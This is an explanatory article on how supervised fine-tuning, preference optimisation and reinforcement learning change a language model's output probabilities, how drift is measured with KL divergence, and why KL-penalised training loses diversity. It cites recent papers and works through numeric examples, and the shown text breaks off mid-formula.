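# How fine-tuning methods change what a language model learns and how far it drifts

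## Fine-tuning and the measurement of drift

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a program that continues documents into one that answers questions, follows instructions, solves math problems or refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning methods differ in what the model learns and how far it moves from where it started. Both differences are easiest to describe in terms of probabilities.

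A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model produces that response 36 percent of the time. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy.

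Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to change the probabilities it assigns to possible responses. Lambert (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A raw pretrained model may continue the pattern by asking the same question about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris. The raw model could probably have given that answer too, but was less likely to. Because the probabilities sum to one, making one response more likely makes others less likely.

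### Three training signals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants, which may be written by people or by a stronger model. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target response. It is a sum with one term per token. A target token with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.1. Raising the probability of an equally good answer in different words does not lower the loss. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both families of methods, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SFT as imitation of expert behaviour.

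In preference optimisation, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. This choice ranks the responses but does not show whether either is good. One method trains a second model, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. When the judges are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Lambert stresses that the judgement covers the whole response rather than the next token, and that the rejected response shows the model what to avoid.

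In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a reward model or an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is correct. A score from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the others. Nobody has to write out good answers, but a response the model never samples is never scored, and each score carries little information. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a model that learns that "21" is wrong without learning whether it made a mistake in the order of operations or in the arithmetic.

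Developers usually combine these signals, in roughly this order. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) on about 10,000 target responses, then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then ran RL on 31,000 prompts. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 (2024) on about a million target responses and a million preference pairs, then ran a small round of RL with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek trained R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with SFT, then a long run of RL, then SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and then more RL. In some later recipes, including those for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, developers train ten or more specialist models and then train a single model to match them.

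The starting model is the model before the round of fine-tuning under study. It may be a raw pretrained model or one that has already been through several rounds. A measurement of drift covers only the round under study.

### Whose responses the model learns from

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, at or near its current state. Off-policy data are responses from any other source, such as a human writer, a stronger model or a much older version of the same model. SFT usually uses off-policy data and RL usually uses on-policy data, but either can use the other kind. A developer can sample responses from the model, keep the correct ones and use them as SFT targets. RL can also run on stale samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) studies asynchronous systems, in which the copy of the model that writes responses may lag behind the copy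 that learns from them.

The term "on-policy" is used loosely. In the strict RL sense, as Lambert notes, on-policy data come from exactly the current version of the model, but people who work on preference tuning often apply the term to anything generated by the starting checkpoint. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) distinguish data generated once by the starting model, data generated afresh by the model at the start of each epoch, and data generated afresh at every step. They call the second kind approximately on-policy. Responses from the starting model are on-policy for the first update and become slightly less so with each later update.

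### KL divergence

To say how far a model has drifted, one has to compare two distributions over responses. The standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the responses y to one prompt,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence from Q to P is the average, over responses weighted by their probability under P, of the logarithm of each response's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though people speak of "KL distance".

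Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After fine-tuning, the model always answers A.

| Answer | Start | Tuned | Term in KL(tuned‖start) | Term in KL(start‖tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.53 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.099 | −0.14 | +0.56 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.005 | +0.46 |
| Sum | | | about 0.39 nats | about 0.73 nats |

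The change is the same in both columns, but the totals differ by nearly a factor of two. KL(tuned‖start) averages over the tuned model's outputs, which are almost always A, so the near-disappearance of C has little effect on the total. KL(start‖tuned) averages over the starting model's outputs, one in ten of which was C. Because C is now a hundred times rarer, it adds a lot to that total. If C fell to exactly zero, KL(start‖tuned) would be infinite, while KL(tuned‖start) would stay at about 0.39.

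New behaviour affects KL(tuned‖start) more than KL(start‖tuned). If the starting model gives an answer once in a million tries and the tuned model gives it once in ten, that answer contributes 0.1 × ln(100,000), or about 1.15 nats, to KL(tuned‖start) and almost nothing to KL(start‖tuned). Roughly, KL(tuned‖start) is sensitive to behaviour the model has gained, and KL(start‖tuned) to behaviour it has lost.

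Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the sum runs over infinitely many strings, so researchers estimate it by sampling responses from P, computing the log-ratio for each and averaging. In the three-answer case, a draw of A from the tuned model gives +0.59 and a draw of B gives −1.40, so a small sample can easily produce a negative estimate, even though the true KL divergence cannot be negative. A popular alternative, due to John Schulman, adds a correction that keeps the value for every draw at zero or above. But a draw of C, which comes up once in a thousand, then scores about 94. Most small samples don't include C and give estimates that are too low, while the few that include it give estimates that are far too high. Amini and colleagues show that the correction is not guaranteed in general to make the estimate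 steadier.

Their own remedy computes KL token by token, which is possible because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. At each position in a response, they compare the two models' next-token distributions given the same preceding text. This comparison is exact because the vocabulary is finite. Summing it along each response and averaging over responses sampled from P gives an estimate of the KL per response, which they prove is never noisier than the plain estimate.

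Per-token averages and per-response sums are easy to confuse. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.05 nats over a 50-token reply and 1 nat over 1,000 tokens of written reasoning. Two papers can report figures hundreds of times apart for the same model if one gives the average and the other gives the sum.

Drift also depends on the prompt. Everything so far concerns a single prompt, but researchers usually report an average over a set of them. A model fine-tuned on chemistry questions may answer those very differently than before, while its answers to recipe requests change little. If drift is 2 nats on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, the average is 0.2 nats, which is not the drift on any of the prompts. In *RL's Razor*, a study of how drift relates to forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measure drift on prompts from the new task. Measuring it on everything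 the model could do before would be more natural, but they consider that infeasible because the set of earlier tasks is vast or even unbounded.

### Two meanings of "forward" and "reverse"

Most of the literature calls the two directions forward and reverse KL instead of writing them out. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the underlying convention, in which one distribution stays fixed while training changes the other, and "forward" puts the fixed one first. The names still cause confusion because papers differ in which distribution they hold fixed.

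Chen and colleagues compare the model with its training target, the distribution that training would reach if it succeeded perfectly. SFT then minimises forward KL, KL(target‖model), because its examples come from the target, while RL with a drift penalty minimises reverse KL, KL(model‖target), because its examples come from the model. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the tuned model with the starting model, so their forward KL is KL(start‖tuned) and their reverse KL is KL(tuned‖start). Shah and colleagues use "reverse KL" for the divergence of the model from a frozen reference copy, which in their experiments is the starting model.

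SFT minimises the forward KL from the training data to the model. This does not guarantee a small KL(start‖tuned), because the starting model does not appear in the SFT loss and only determines where training begins. Lambert's textbook uses "forward" and "reverse" for both comparisons within one chapter, though Lambert warns in the accompanying lecture slides that the penalty towards the reference model and the KL "shape" of the optimisation are different things. Lambert adds there that the equivalence between RL and reverse KL holds only with the penalty switched on.

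With the penalty on, the two comparisons are no longer separate. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* observes that the penalty helps define both the target and the divergence that training minimises. Predicting what such a model will do takes more than the textbook intuition that forward KL spreads probability over the whole target while reverse KL settles on part of it. Writing out both distributions, as in KL(tuned‖start), makes clear which divergence is meant.

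### Four outcomes that a single number hides

A model fine-tuned on algebra problems can do well on problems like those it trained on but fail on variants, such as the same equations inside a story or under a changed rule. Abilities that the training didn't cover, such as translating French or writing code, may survive or decay. The model's behavior outside the task may also change. For example, it may flatter users more or comply with requests that it used to refuse.

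Studies often combine some of these. The "new task" score of Shenfeld and colleagues comes from held-out questions of the same task, so it measures fit and gives little information about variants. Chen and colleagues report a gain, the rise in accuracy on the target task, and a drop, the average fall in accuracy across other tasks. Those other tasks include two safety tests alongside mathematics and general knowledge. Including safety tests makes sense because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour, but the average then mixes lost ability with changed conduct. A model that got six points worse at mathematics and six points better on a safety test would show no average drop across the two.

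KL divergence doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones either. In the three-answer example, shifting probability from B and C to A gives a divergence of 0.39 nats in one direction and 0.73 in the other, whatever the answers are. If A is correct and the others are mistakes, the model has learned something. If all three are correct, it has lost variety and gained nothing. If C was a polite and appropriate refusal, the model has almost stopped refusing.

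## What a model learns from target responses

### One training step

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra". In one step of SFT, the training software runs the model over the prompt and the target response together. At each position in the response, the model receives the prompt and the target's earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. It then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The loss at that position is the target token's negative log-probability, also called the cross-entropy.

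The software then works out how much the loss would change if each token's score rose slightly. This slope, called the gradient, equals the token's predicted probability, minus one if the token is the target. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction. If the target is "Canberra" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.6, the step pushes "Canberra" up by 0.7, "Sydney" down by 0.6, and all the other tokens down by a total of 0.1. The software moves the scores indirectly, by making small changes to the parameters that produced them. The same parameters produce the scores for every other prompt, so answers to unrelated questions can shift too.

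In SFT, the earlier tokens always come from the target, so the model gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compare SFT to behaviour cloning, an older method of copying recorded experts, which has the same weakness. One error puts the learner in a situation that is missing from the expert's recordings, and more errors follow.

### Covering the data

Write q for the distribution of responses in the training data and π for the model. The average loss on a prompt is then

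−Σ q(y) · ln π(y) = KL(q‖π) + H(q),

where H(q), the entropy of the data, measures how varied the responses are. Nothing the model does can change H(q), which is why SFT minimises KL(data‖model), as Chen and colleagues show.

Like KL(start‖tuned), this divergence rises far more when the model leaves out something in the data than when it adds something new. If 5 percent of the demonstrations contain a certain arithmetic mistake, the model with the lowest loss makes that mistake 5 percent of the time. A model that made it once in a million responses, and otherwise matched the data, would have a KL of about 0.49 nats. A model that matched the data 99 percent of the time and wrote nonsense the other 1 percent would have a KL of only 0.01 nats. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the KL grows without limit as the model's probability of producing anything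 in the data approaches zero. The formula treats a typo, a verbal tic, a political opinion and a clever proof alike.

A developer may want a model to imitate some features of the demonstrations but not others. For this, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, suggests minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(model‖data), which requires sampling responses from the model during training.

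Real datasets usually hold one response per prompt, so a model would reach the lowest possible loss by always giving that response. Developers normally stop training well before this point and rely on what the model learns from one prompt carrying over to similar ones.

### Three answers, two updates

The earlier three-answer example shows how an SFT step differs from an RL step. Suppose B and C are correct and A is wrong. The SFT dataset happens to demonstrate C. The RL run gives B and C a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, and it uses the basic policy-gradient method. In this method, the average push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward, which is 0.5 here.

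| Answer | Correct | Start | SFT push (C demonstrated) | Average RL push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | yes | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.20 |
| C | yes | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.05 |

SFT pushes the correct answer B down almost as hard as the wrong answer A, because the loss depends only on which answer the dataset demonstrates, not on whether other answers are also correct. RL pushes both correct answers up, but it pushes B four times as hard as C because the model already produces B four times as often. The RL pushes are also smaller overall. If a dataset demonstrated B and C equally often, the average SFT pushes on A, B and C would be −0.5, +0.1 and +0.4, so SFT pushes B down in the table only because nobody demonstrated it.

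*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SFT step equals a policy-gradient step in which only an exact match with the demonstration earns a reward, multiplied by one over the model's probability of that demonstration. In the example, rewarding only C gives average RL pushes of −0.05, −0.04 and +0.09, and dividing them by C's probability, 0.1, gives the table's SFT column. The multiplier is larger when the demonstrated response is less probable, and Wu and colleagues blame this for SFT's poor results on new problems.

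Dynamic fine-tuning cancels the inverse-probability factor by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model from Alibaba, averaged 15.9 percent on five maths benchmarks before either method was applied, 18.0 percent after ordinary SFT, and 31.6 percent after dynamic fine-tuning.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a broader study, *Beyond Log Likelihood*, where the starting model was already strong. Before any fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version of the maths model gave the tokens of the training solutions an average probability of 0.81. SFT on all tokens raised its score from 20.2 to 22.7 percent, while SFT that ignored every token with a probability below 0.2 raised it to 38.2 percent. For such a model, the unlikely tokens in a solution seem to be mostly noise, such as one author's choice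 of words. On medical questions, where the average token probability was about 0.5, changing the loss made little difference.

### Confident conflicts

A token can be improbable because the model is undecided among many continuations or because it is nearly certain of a different one. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases using the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when one or two tokens take almost all the probability. In text that a model samples itself, tokens are either probable or come at points where the model was undecided. SFT data from an outside source also contain a cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy. Diao and colleagues call these "confident conflicts" and give the example of a model that predicts "ball" with high confidence when the target is "truncated icosahedron". In their maths data,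 the cluster consisted largely of specific names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise.

In a conflict, nearly all of the gradient's downward push falls on one prediction that the model was sure of. If the model gives "ball" a probability of 0.98 and the target 0.001, the gradient pushes the target's logit up with a strength of 0.999 and the logit of "ball" down with a strength of 0.98. If the model had spread its probability evenly over twenty tokens, including the target, the push on the target would be about the same, 0.95, but the push on each of the other tokens would be only 0.05. Diao and colleagues argue that reversing a confident prediction takes large parameter changes, and that these changes overwrite general abilities.

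They tested this by switching off the loss for tokens in the lowest 15 percent on both measures, and forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks. They then built a gentler version that multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled between zero and one. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 19,000 maths solutions with correct answers from a far larger Qwen model.

| Training | Maths average | General average |
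|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.3 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 63.5 | 78.1 |
| Entropy-weighted SFT | 69.3 | 80.1 |

Entropy weighting kept the small gain in maths and cut the loss in general ability from 4.6 points to 1.0. It cut that loss from 3.2 points to 1.1 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 6.0 to 3.9 on Zhipu's GLM4-9B. The solutions had correct answers, so bad answers in the data can't explain the damage. Dynamic fine-tuning, which shrinks the training loss on every improbable token whether or not the model was confident, protected general ability less and made maths worse. The same method had nearly doubled the score of a raw maths model, but the model it harmed had already learned to solve such problems.

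Most of the 4.6-point loss comes from a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5. The score on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.6. The conflicting tokens do have some value. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, the maths score dropped to 65.6, below the starting model's. They also warn against using entropy weighting to correct an outdated fact, because a correction is itself a confident conflict.

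### Format or knowledge

In 2023 there was good reason to think that target responses add very little to what a pretrained model has already learned. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. In 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, human judges rated its answers equal or better. Against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the figure was 65 percent. In their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", they proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

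The claim went further than the evidence, because judges who compare two answers to an everyday request respond to tone and layout as well as substance, and the 300 test prompts were a poor test of performance on hard problems. Later work gave the hypothesis some support. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that SFT mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), five models answered factual questions best after 240 training examples, and training on more examples often made them worse.

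Testing the hypothesis properly requires a definition of "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted a change as superficial if retraining only the model's final layer could reproduce it. By that definition, much of what fine-tuning does is superficial, especially for safety and avoiding toxic language, but a good part of the improvement in mathematical reasoning is not.

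In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that a model can contain knowledge that can't be read from its last layer. They ask instead how many bits of added information a model needs to reach a given score. They wrote programs that adapt a pretrained model with a prompt, a few training examples or a small set of extra parameters, and measured each program's compressed length. Prompts and examples add to that length only the information the model could not have predicted.

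The pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2 percent. That is too little information to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability. Olmo3 needed a program of 151 kilobytes to reach 78.4 percent, and even the largest programs did not improve much on that. The smaller SmolLM3 levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes.

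Critics of the hypothesis pointed out that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this and include the target score in their definition, which answers the objection by making the hypothesis a matter of degree. A few kilobytes are enough for competent school maths, but this result doesn't show how much data a developer would need to reach the best attainable performance. It also concerns tasks that pretraining covered well.

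### New facts

SFT would clearly have to teach the model any fact it has never seen. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 ever answered them correctly across many attempts, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly in proportion to the number learned. After a long run on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 56 percent of the questions it had reliably known, compared with 96 percent when training stopped early. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that developers should stop training early or filter out unknown facts.

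A popular explanation was that a model trained to state facts it doesn't know learns a habit of making things up. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), who cite this explanation from John Schulman and others, tested it in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in newer models. When they trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 percent and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained the model only on known facts.

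Next they taught the model invented places and their supposed countries. Some names blended real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random codes. The model learned every new fact in both cases. Its score on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million blended names, but by at most 4 after a million codes. Names halfway between the two caused an intermediate drop. Interference is a likelier cause than a general habit of bluffing or a shortage of storage space, since either of those would have appeared with the codes as well. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also shifts its answers for similar names, such as Milan, towards Greece.

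Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly. Their result therefore doesn't show whether SFT also teaches models to guess at things they never knew.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar spread with invented biographies. When every training fact in a category was new, such as people's university subjects, accuracy on known facts in that category fell by more than half. Keeping some known facts in the category made the drop considerably smaller. The model had begun to pay less attention to the person's name in the question, and training on a small number of known facts at the end largely restored both attention and accuracy. The errors spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. *How do language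 models learn facts?* (2025) reports that mixing in old facts only partly prevented such losses.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts to about 2 points by adding a KL penalty that kept the model close to an earlier snapshot of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, so new facts need not displace old ones. The damage is also milder in ordinary instruction tuning. When they fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 general instructions, its factual accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

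### Behaviour the model almost never samples

Despite these costs, SFT can teach a model a response it almost never produces, which reward training can't do in practice. Suppose only one response to a prompt is correct, and the model produces it once in a million attempts. A demonstration of that response produces a push of almost 1, while the average policy-gradient push is about one millionth. If GRPO samples sixteen responses to the prompt, the chance that one of them is correct is about 16 in a million. Otherwise, all sixteen scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is why developers use demonstrations to get a model to call an unfamiliar tool or start writing out long chains of reasoning.

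The direction of the KL divergence makes a similar difference when a model learns from a teacher. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two directions on a small Qwen model. On news facts that were new to the model, accuracy reached 38 percent with KL(teacher‖model) and 11 percent with KL(model‖teacher), which averages over the model's own responses. The gap was much narrower on a tool-use task where the model started at 34 percent. There, KL(teacher‖model) reached 66 percent and KL(model‖teacher) reached 56 percent. *UOPD* (2026), a method for training agents, uses both directions. It applies KL(model‖teacher) to the agent actions it keeps and ordinary SFT to the teacher's corrections, which the agent would rarely have tried.

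The puzzles in the study by Li and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Each puzzle shows a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, and the models gave the target tokens an average probability of about 0.01. Multiplying the loss by the token's probability, which helped so much in maths, reduces the push on such a token from 0.99 to about 0.01. A policy gradient with a reward for an exact match would give the same push on average. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35 percent of the puzzles with ordinary SFT and none with the weighted loss. Three other models, two of them smaller, solved less than 2 percent even with ordinary SFT.

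## The KL penalty and what it permits

Many small RL steps can move a model far from where it started. If training maximises only reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It happens even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration. A developer with a perfect measure of story quality would get a model that answers every request for a story with the same story. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward made a model's text less fluent and less varied.

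The usual remedy is to put a price on drift. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, which is usually the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(tuned‖reference).

The coefficient β (beta) sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of drift. With β = 0.1, a change that adds 2 nats of drift is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.2. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so rewards from 0 to 10 with β = 1 give the same target as rewards from 0 to 1 with β = 0.1. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

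### The optimum

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. Write π(y) for the tuned model's probability of response y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability and r(y) for the reward. Writing out the KL divergence and taking −β outside the sum turns the objective into

−β Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This would be a KL divergence times −β if the quantities in square brackets added up to one. Call their total Z. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper distribution,

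π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Z depends only on the rewards, β and the reference model, so training can't change it. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*, where the divergence is zero.

The optimal distribution is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference".

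In this example, the same three answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. C has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0.

| β | A | B | C | KL(tuned‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.341 | 0.232 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.244 | 0.451 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.00023 | 0.00018 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

A model that always answered C would have a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the reference, and its average reward would rise from 0.1 to 1. At β = 1, the penalty of 2.30 exceeds the reward gain of 0.9, so the change lowers the objective. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.23, so the change raises it. A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 4 in every row because they have the same reward.

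### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. For example, if β = 1 and the reward is the log probability that a response is inoffensive, then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that the response is inoffensive.

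In the three-answer case, the odds of C start at 1 to 9, and a reward of 1 multiplies them by 2.72 at β = 1. At β = 0.5, the same reward multiplies them by 2.72 twice, as two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 2.72 ten times, so a small β amounts to treating the reward as overwhelming evidence.

Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while non-RL methods that minimise a KL divergence work well, so the benefit comes from the divergence. The claim that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term looks weaker now. Several developers have dropped the penalty from runs with verifiable rewards, and when Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of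 code, the run without a penalty did best. The collapsed policy is still the optimum of such a run, but a finite run can stop well before reaching it.

The Bayesian account also has gaps that Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't explain why, in RLHF experiments, the average reward rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and it offers little help in choosing β. The posterior may also be a distribution that no setting of the model's parameters can produce exactly.

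### What reward can change

A response that the reference model can never produce stays impossible at the optimum, because multiplying its zero probability by any number gives zero. However, language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, and the optimum can make an unlikely response common if its reward is high enough relative to β. Suppose the reference model gives a response once in a million attempts, and that response earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With β = 0.05, the optimum multiplies the response's weight by about 485 million, and the tuned model gives it 99.8 percent of the time. The penalty would permit this change, but in practice the model hardly ever samples the response, so training never gets to reward it.

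Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and shows what happens to their relative probability:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = ref(y₁) / ref(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential term in their probability ratio is 1 for any β. Suppose B and C are both correct and each earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives B a probability of 0.8 and C a probability of 0.2, the same 4 to 1 ratio as before. Lowering β takes probability away from the wrong answer A but doesn't raise C's probability relative to B's.

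When β is small, unequal rewards cause the opposite problem. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives an example in which two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the higher-reward response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A reward model's scores are rarely accurate enough to justify so strong a preference.

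The paper builds its explanation of lost diversity on these two properties. A verifiable reward usually gives every correct answer a 1, so the model keeps favouring the kind of solution it already favoured. With a graded reward and a small β, an answer that scores only slightly higher than the others gets nearly all the probability. In both cases, a model with few distinct answers is the optimum of the developer's objective, so better optimisation or more compute would only bring the model closer to it.

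Between these two cases, β determines whether a higher reward outweighs a lower reference probability. In a simulation in the same paper, one good answer had a reward of 0.75 and was about 6.7 times as probable under the reference model as another good answer with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the preference flips at β = 0.25 / ln 6.7, or about 0.13. Consistent with this, the simulated policy switched from the first answer to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

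*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but reaches the apparently opposite conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but it shows only that every response keeps a nonzero probability. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition but will practically never be sampled. Preserving useful variety requires a target that gives all the good answers substantial probability.

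### Rival explanations of lost diversity

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) instead blame the way training approaches the target. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, they argue that minimising KL(π‖π*) makes a model concentrate on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that this textbook behaviour depends on the model being too rigid to match its target, as when a single bell curve is fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the target whichever direction of the KL divergence it minimises, so the shape of the target determines the outcome. This argument holds when training runs to the end. If training stops early, the model may have found one region of the target and missed another, and both explanations could then apply.

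*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the average reward itself and finds that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. In the earlier policy-gradient example, B and C were equally correct, but the average push was +0.20 on B and +0.05 on C, so a step without a penalty raises the ratio of their probabilities above 4 to 1. With the penalty, the optimum restores the 4-to-1 ratio. The penalty can therefore preserve the reference model's variety among equally good answers but can't increase it.

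Both papers propose changing the reward. The 2026 paper divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The penalty then only has to keep the model near the reference. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* instead gives a bonus to good responses that the reference model rarely produces. The bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the most likely good response is under the reference model. For C at β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the optimum becomes an even split between B and C. In the paper's experiments with language models and models that design molecules, the bonus made the output more varied without lowering its quality.

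A third proposal is to reverse the direction of the KL penalty. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, solved fewer problems when a problem counted as solved if any of many attempts succeeded. The paper recommends KL(reference‖tuned), which in effect keeps training the model on the reference model's responses.

The reversed penalty has a different optimum, β · ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. When only C earns a reward and β is 0.1, C ends at 0.91, instead of 0.9996 under the usual penalty, and A and B keep 0.05 and 0.04. But A and B are still in the ratio of 5 to 4, and two correct answers with equal rewards would also keep their old proportions. The reversed penalty can therefore stop a model from losing answers, but it does not particularly help a rare correct one. The extra variety is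 not always useful either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the usual direction worked better for maths on a small Qwen model, probably because the reversed one kept the model's probability spread over more answers than the task required.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

All of this assumes that the software applies the penalty in the formula. In practice it has to estimate that penalty from sampled responses. Developers call the plain log-ratio K1 and Schulman's corrected version K3:

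K1 = ln( π(y) / ref(y) )

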